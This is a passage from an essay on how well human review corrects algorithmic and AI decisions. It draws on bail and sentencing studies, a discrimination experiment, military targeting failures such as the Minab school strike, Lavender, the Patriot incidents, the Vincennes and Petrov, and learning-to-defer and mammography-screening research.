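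These results assume that the line stays straight where there are few judges to check it. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the software. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, so the judges weren't just concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. The software was a basic points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm.

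A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to judges. Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave judges a risk score in about half of some 1,900 cases and withheld it in the rest. The score made little difference to what the judges decided. A later analysis of the trial found that showing judges the score did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate. But following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to a judge, because it would have meant requiring cash bail from too many people who didn't need it.

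The two findings are compatible, because the courts used different software and the researchers asked different questions. The Wisconsin analysis counted unnecessary cash bail as a mistake, while Angelova and colleagues held the share of people released constant and counted only misconduct after release. A court that worried only about offences it failed to predict might rank the Wisconsin judge and the score differently.

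### What marked the better judges

The judges who beat the software did not defer to it more, since they overruled it about as often as the others. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree didn't predict who they were either. The only background that did was police work. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. (That group is a blurry one. The data were too noisy to identify the best judges individually, so the researchers compared judges who were very likely worse than the software with everyone else.)

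The weaker and better judges responded in almost the same way to the facts the software used. They differed in how they used the rest of the file, such as the defendant's address and warnings from court staff. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was of much use in predicting risk. They were also more willing to release people whose files contained warnings that did predict trouble. They relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and money problems.

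The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

So having information that the AI lacks helps only if the reviewer knows which facts matter. Every judge had the full file, and most of them seem to have made worse decisions because of it. Bail judges have little chance to learn which facts matter. They never find out that a person they jailed was harmless, but they may well hear if someone they released kills somebody. If they learn from experience at all, they probably learn to jail too many people. The welfare caseworker who phones an applicant about a suspicious payment is in a much better position to learn, because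 the answer may come the same afternoon.

Public attention is a poor substitute for this kind of feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their earlier practice, and the rate of misconduct before trial barely changed.

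### When the prediction is right but the judge objects

The law requires those bail judges to consider only the risk of trouble before trial. Sentencing judges have several aims, so they can have good reason to go against an accurate prediction.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia's risk scores, which the state introduced partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The scores did influence judges. In early results presented under the same title (Doleac, 2019), scoring just above the low-risk cut-off raised an offender's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. But judges also systematically departed from the recommendations, and there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

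One reason was that the judges were more lenient with young offenders. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so their age raised their risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A study that measures only reoffending will count these overrides as mistakes. Many voters would approve of them, and a state that wants such mercy shouldn't treat it as a failure of review.

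The overrides in Kentucky are harder to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases, even though the predictions of risk stayed the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. Reviewers can therefore agree with software to avoid blame rather than because they judged the case the same way.

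Judges did not extend this leniency equally. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an early version of the research, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Albright (2023) found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

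Reviewers can also fail to object when a government changes what its software recommends. American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations had become much more common. Supervisors offset some of that resistance by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. This is discouraging for anyone who counts on officials to resist a harsh policy. Some officers may have agreed with the new policy, and others may have expected their supervisors to overrule them.

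### A fair AI and an unfair one

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of numbers as they could. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender.

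The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The "fair" AI used neither.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Roughly a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

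The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when either AI strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Even this weak influence affected who got chosen. In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that professionals without an AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to choose fewer Italians.

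The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with either AI as with none. Before they began, each had said what kind of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Using the fair AI did not reduce this bias, and the reviewers also failed to correct for the bias in the other AI's recommendations.

Overruling the AI also cost the bankers money. Bankers who lent 100 units got back about 109 without an AI and between 107 and 110 with one, which is no better than choosing at random. They would have got back 115 by following the fair AI's recommendations and 120 by following the generic AI's. The AIs' advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants.

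The experiment gave reviewers little chance to be useful. They saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did, and couldn't interview anyone or ask for a reference. In Che and Kartik's model, a difference of opinion can motivate a reviewer to look for evidence, but these reviewers had no more evidence to find. The call screeners in Allegheny County could draw on the phone call and the original records, while these professionals had little to add except their preferences. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on reviewers who see only the AI's summary of a case, but they are weaker evidence about reviewers who can investigate.

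The professionals were also poor judges of their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI followed it no more than the others did. Those who used the generic AI rated it just as fair as users of the fair AI rated theirs. An employer who wants to know whether reviewers are correcting a biased system will learn little by asking them.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed fairness mostly in relation to their employers, and they generally put company policy ahead of their own view of what was fair. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it isn't surprising, because a loan officer who rejects a profitable recommendation for being discriminatory may have to explain the lost profit to a manager. If the bank accepts the discrimination, asking its employees to review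 the AI is unlikely to stop it.

The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on how their earlier decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. That is sensible, but while a bank can easily tell a loan officer which of their approved loans went bad, it can't easily tell them which rejected applicants would have repaid.

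## What human approval did in real strikes and false alarms

An officer who approves an air strike may never learn who was in the building, whereas a bank eventually finds out which of its loans went bad. An army that does find out who was there may not tell anyone. Evidence from war therefore consists mostly of a few disasters and near misses that investigators or journalists later reconstructed. In each case, it helps to ask what information the person had that the machine lacked, how long they had to decide, whether they could refuse, and what difference their approval made.

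### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Teachers were still phoning parents to fetch their children. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

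The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so almost everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. By June the United States had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But the New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have sent a Tomahawk cruise missile into the school.

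The school had once been part of the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes satellite images showing that a wall and separate entrances divided it from the base by early 2016, and that it had a play area by 2017. The target database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains, apparently never included these changes. One person familiar with the strike said officials had identified the building as a factory.

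At least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. But the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others looked at the site several more times, and nobody corrected the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

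Pentagon leaders pressed their subordinates for targets as the war approached, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's reporting. Analysts had time to update only the targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Both the old database and its replacement marked the Iranian entries as needing an update before use. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, for what two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* called "expediency".

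Planners had the weeks before the war to check fixed targets like the school, so their time for review didn't depend on the pace of the strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times, or about one every minute and a half. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a target with recent satellite images and search for it online, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working week.

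The people in charge could also have refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that legal advisers review each target and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it, whether or not AI proposed it. The public doesn't know who approved the school as a target. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A human probably did make the final decision at Minab, but this didn't protect the school, because the person approving the target seems to have relied on the same wrong entry as whoever proposed it.

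American doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command did the vetting. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

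### What Maven did, and who was at fault

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when protests led the company to pull out, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen. During the planning for Iran, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also includes Anthropic's Claude, which summarises documents and, according to Air Force Times, drafts a legal justification for each strike. Drafting the justification is worrying because a lawyer who starts from a finished one has less reason to form an independent view.

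Reports differ on how much of the target list came from AI. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Air Force Times says the software generated hundreds of coordinates.

No public evidence establishes whether Maven proposed the school as a target. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official said he would be surprised if the building hadn't already been on a target list. Amnesty International USA complained in June that AI's part in the decision was still undisclosed. It noted that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to choose targets.

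Some former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. A scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. On this view, the military needed more AI, since software can read far more than an overworked analyst. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to examine.

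Others think the military relied on AI to strike faster than people could check. Cooper said AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. But finding out whether a factory has become a school still took an analyst's attention. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. If 99.9% of the entries behind them had been correct, five or six would still have been wrong. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

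The reported facts support the first view of where the error came from, since people left the entry uncorrected and overrode the warnings. But Albergotti is too confident that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because software using the same database would have repeated it. The second view may help explain why nobody caught the error in time, although leaders in a hurry could have rushed their analysts even without Maven.

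Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams, which took part in planning strikes, by 90%. Central Command's spokesman denied that it had only one person left working on civilian harm. These teams were the most useful kind of reviewer because they looked for reasons not to strike. A former official quoted by TribLIVE said work on updating the no-strike lists, which name places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack, had stopped under Defense Secretary Hegseth. But he also said the list was known to be out of date while he worked at the Pentagon, and the analyst's note dates from 2019, so keeping the staff would have improved the school's chances but might not have saved it.

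This type of formal inquiry can lead to disciplinary action, according to Al-Monitor (2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. On 13 July, 25 senators sent a letter demanding the full report and a plan to prevent a repetition (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). An American official told Cohen that Central Command was still examining the case because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump said he doubted there could be "a conclusive report". The findings were still unreleased at the end of July, according to *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (Alaska Native News, 2026), and appear to have remained so through early December.

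The known changes to targeting checks are modest. The military brought in more analysts to vet targets during the campaign, and the Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents. Neither change stops a commander from approving a target whose entry is flagged as out of date, and no public rule appears to either.

### Twenty seconds for each name

At Minab, reviewers had weeks and didn't use them. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target.

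In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender used surveillance data, such as people's contacts and chat groups, to score almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were right.

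One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and this check could catch only the women among them. It would miss a man who shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone.

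The officers could apparently say no, and they might have learned something new from the raw intelligence. But the army did not require them to look at it, according to Abraham's sources. The officer who described the 20-second checks said he added no value beyond a stamp of approval.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent examination while tired officers spend only 20 seconds on each target. But Abraham's account rests on six anonymous people, and no outsider has been able to measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

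Much of the harm would have happened even with a better check on identity. Abraham's sources said that commanders permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant, and that the army often bombed such men at home with their families. The army says it assesses each strike individually and doesn't attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. If the sources are right, people set the limit on civilian deaths, and a perfectly accurate list of militants would not have changed it.

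### The Patriot crews of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to information from other units about what was in the air. They fired at the jet and killed both airmen aboard.

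The crew could have held fire, but they had almost no information that the computer lacked. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it. They also criticised the training, which had taught crews to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

The next day an American F-16 pilot mistook another Patriot battery's radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. The missile hit the radar but injured nobody.

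On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18. Commanders had by then put the launchers on standby to give people more control. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the computers showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed them. The officer did not realise that this order amounted to approval to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

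The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had almost certainly succeeded each time. But coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in airspace monitored by about 60 Patriot units, so even a very low rate of mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles could produce a few shootdowns. The board noted that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews learned to trust the software, and it recommended more human control.

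That way of working suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so an ambiguous object was much more likely to be friendly than in the war the designers had planned for. Someone in the chain of command knew this, but nobody had trained the crew to use it.

### Correct data on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread correct data about an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system accurately tracked the plane, which was climbing at less than 400 knots and transmitting a civilian signal. But sailors told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards them and speeding up.

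Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. A sailor checked a timetable of commercial flights but missed this one, and an officer suggested that the plane might be an airliner. Rogers gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on the plane died.

The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that expectation. They also remembered the attack on the *Stark* in the same waters a year earlier. The equipment made the mistake easier to make, because the large displays did not show altitude, and sailors had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was rising or falling.

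David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but he raised no objection before the *Vincennes* fired. His ship had less of the noise and confusion of a gun battle.

This case is probably the best historical evidence for Ronald Arkin's view that a machine without fear could make better decisions than a frightened person. A rule that compared the recorded height, speed and signal with those of an attacking fighter might well have spared the airliner. The case is weaker evidence for letting Aegis fire by itself, because nobody knows how the Navy would have written the rule, or what else Aegis would have shot down under it. It does show that a human decision can introduce an error that the machine hadn't made.

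### The officer who distrusted the warning

Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes to decide, and the warning on his screen was false. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were about as bad as they had ever been.

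Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, because the five reported would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. He knew that the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, though it could not yet have detected any missiles. He later said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about fifty-fifty. Investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

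Some invented numbers illustrate how much his background knowledge helped. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, a real attack is a tenth as likely as a fault. If only one attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while most faults would show just a few, a real attack becomes about a thousandth as likely as a fault. This reasoning requires an expectation of what a real attack would look like, which the software did not have, but it does not require better sensor data.

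Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he kept a false warning from reaching leaders who would have had very little time to assess it. His superiors might also have dismissed the alarm or waited for radar confirmation, so the popular claim that he saved the world can't be proved. The army reprimanded him for not filling in his log.

### Maven in Somalia

The cases so far are single events. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, looks for a pattern across many strikes. The military began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017, in Iraq and Syria and at the Baledogle airbase in Somalia. The study reports that civilian harm increased after the military began using the AI, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

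Comparing the years before and after Maven can't show that it caused the increase, because the war also changed. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and later that year he replaced the general rules he had inherited from the Obama administration. By the military's count, strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. If each strike carried the same risk to civilians, the additional strikes alone would raise expected civilian deaths by 80%. A rise in deaths per strike could also come from the looser rules, or from journalists and human rights groups finding deaths they would once have missed.

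Comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months would be a much better test, but outsiders can't do this because the military keeps secret how many strikes used it. Civilian harm might have risen more without the software. The finding is still useful for challenging officials who say that AI makes targeting more precise, since they have the records that could demonstrate it and haven't published them. The study can't show what effect human approval had, because American strikes needed a person's decision both before and after Maven arrived.

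Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is known. In October 2019 American forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to NPR, the vehicle carried a farm worker named Barakat and two friends on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

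The software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to decide, in the middle of a raid, whether it was a threat. The commander hadn't noticed the vehicle until the software found it, and so can't have known much about who was inside.

### The cases nobody hears about

Petrov stands out because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like and acted on it when the machine's report didn't match it. The 2019 analyst had the equivalent knowledge about Minab but no part in approving the strike. The time available doesn't explain who decided correctly, since Petrov and Rogers each had a few minutes and the planners of the Minab strike had weeks. Authority doesn't explain it either, because nearly everyone involved could have said no, with the officer who readied the Patriot launchers as the main exception.

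These cases are a very biased sample, so one success among so many failures doesn't show that human approval is almost worthless. A mistaken strike that kills over a hundred children gets an inquiry and months of press coverage. When a reviewer spots a playground in a picture and removes the target from the list, no strike happens and the press has nothing to report. Even Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s.

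A list of famous cases leaves out nearly all such decisions. In 1980 Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether the United States might be under attack. None led to a launch, though most of those officers probably had an easier decision than Petrov.

The sample also misses wrongful vetoes, since people seldom learn what a spared target went on to do. Armies also influence which of their mistakes become known. A retired service member told Just Security that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry". Mistakes that kill one or two people in a remote place, with no camera present, are the least likely to be investigated.

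No one can calculate a catch rate or a wrongful veto rate from cases chosen this way. The armies could estimate both rates much better, since they can record what the software proposed, what the reviewer decided and what the strike hit. Cohen's sources say that after the Minab strike, American leaders did not order the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the intelligence on a strike. An official replied that the formal inquiry was meant to replace it.

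## Which decisions to keep for people, and how to keep reviewers useful

Even an army that knew how often its reviewers catch errors would still have to choose which actions they should review. One answer is to require a person's approval only when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and when that person is in a position to spot it. The AI would handle everything else alone or under a less demanding safeguard.

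Refusing housing benefit should require human approval if the caseworker can phone the applicant, because a family may lose its home and the call may reveal the mistake. A planned strike on a building should too, because analysts can check the target against recent satellite images. An AI agent's edit to a file usually shouldn't, because the programmer can restore the old version. Firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile shouldn't require approval either. A mistake there could kill people, but an officer with two seconds and the same radar track as the computer can't tell whether firing is a mistake.

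### Choosing by stakes

The simplest way to select cases for approval is by how much harm a mistake would do. The welfare office could require approval for refusals and let the software grant benefits alone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would send its staff about eight requests per 1,000 actions, which might be few enough for them to read.

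Such a rule depends on the kind of action, so it still works when the AI misjudges the case. If every strike on a fixed building needs approval, a person must approve the strike whether the database lists the building as a factory or a school. But in some organisations, almost every decision is high-stakes. A command that hits 1,000 targets in a day would spend as much of its reviewers' time on a missile launcher in open desert as on a building in a town. To ration that time, it has to estimate where a reviewer would help.

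### Choosing by who is likelier to be right

Computer scientists call one way of making that estimate learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train a system to do it. The developers need past cases for which they have both the correct answer and a human expert's answer. The system learns to answer new cases and also to predict when the expert would do better. In its basic form, the rule is:

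Give the case to the expert if P(expert is right) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right)

An expert who is right 85% of the time should decide a case when the AI's confidence is 60%, but not when it is 97%.

Accuracy alone is a poor target when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Suppose the software is 94% sure that a refusal is right, and a caseworker would judge it correctly 90% of the time. The basic rule leaves the decision to the software. But if a wrong refusal does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, sending the refusal unchecked has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20, or 1.2. The caseworker would let through a tenth of the wrong refusals, losing 0.12, and block a tenth of the right ones, losing 0.09. Even with another 0.15 or so for delay and the caseworker's time, the expected loss with review is only about 0.36. Developers can train the software to treat some mistakes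 as worse than others, but someone has to decide how much worse they are.

Most work on learning to defer also assumes that people perform equally well whichever cases they get. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) instead measured how people respond. They paid 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, but the AI could not.

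When the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure.

The economists then tested several ways of dividing the work, using 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

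| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Giving people only the uncertain statements produced the best results and took less than half the time. Showing them the AI's estimate for those statements added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues, who studied radiologists, similarly concluded that a hospital should usually give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help.

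As AI gets more accurate, fewer decisions are worth giving to people. The economists estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The newer model judged 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%. But its accuracy advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, or one more right answer for about every 35 human checks. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83%.

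These reviewers were amateurs checking trivia. A caseworker who can phone the applicant should contribute more than they did. The scoring also counted every mistake equally, but one wrong entry on a target list can matter more than a thousand wrong answers about Wikipedia.

### Two readers for the riskiest scans

Breast screening provides the best real-world test of using AI to direct human attention. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either that system or one in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Hospital Healthcare, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read scans that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

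*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Doctors later diagnosed 1.55 of these "interval" cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening missed many more cancers than standard screening. AI-supported screening caught 80.5%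 of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports moving human effort towards the riskiest cases but doesn't show that clinics can remove it from the rest. The AI's marks may also explain part of the benefit.

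Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, estimated what would happen if radiologists didn't read the scans that AI tagged as normal. Their German study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women. The software tagged 57% of the scans as normal, but radiologists read them anyway, and the AI group's cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher than with ordinary screening. If the clinics had left those scans unread, the researchers estimated, the rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary screening, and the clinics would have called back 15% fewer women. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

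### When the AI is confident and wrong

All of these schemes except the one based on stakes rely on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gives the usual standard, calibration, which means that answers the AI gives with 98% confidence should be right 98% of the time. This is an average, so the errors can still be concentrated in one group. Suppose the welfare software is 98% confident in each of 1,000 refusals, and 20 are wrong. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all 20 errors could fall among the 25 applicants who use a new payment app, because the software mistakes transfers between friends for wages. It would then be wrong about 80% of those applicants, and its high confidence would keep the office from showing their cases to anyone.

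The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often can't assess the limits of their own abilities. It adds that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over. One of its examples is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and hit it, killing the car's driver.

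The school in Minab would have posed the same problem. Software that relied on the target database could have classified the building as military with high confidence. This is a good reason to keep requiring human approval for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, however confident the AI is.

For other decisions, the office can audit a random sample of the confident cases, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of the automatic refusals are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 has a 60% chance of finding no errors, and must check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Small groups, such as users of a new payment app, need separate samples.

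Choosing which cases people review can also make the reviewers less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral systems send people a lopsided mix. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two diagnoses made up about 3% of the training images. Systems that sent people a tenth of all X-rays sent them 38 to 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two types. People who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than people who saw a more even mix, apparently because they didn't expect so many of the same kind and began to doubt correct answers. This differs from the rare-target effect, in which people miss the uncommon type. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might help.

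### Keeping reviewers alert

Airports have long used planted test cases to keep reviewers alert. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then reveals the test once the screener has responded. Screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and managers get each screener's catch rate. Jeremy Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

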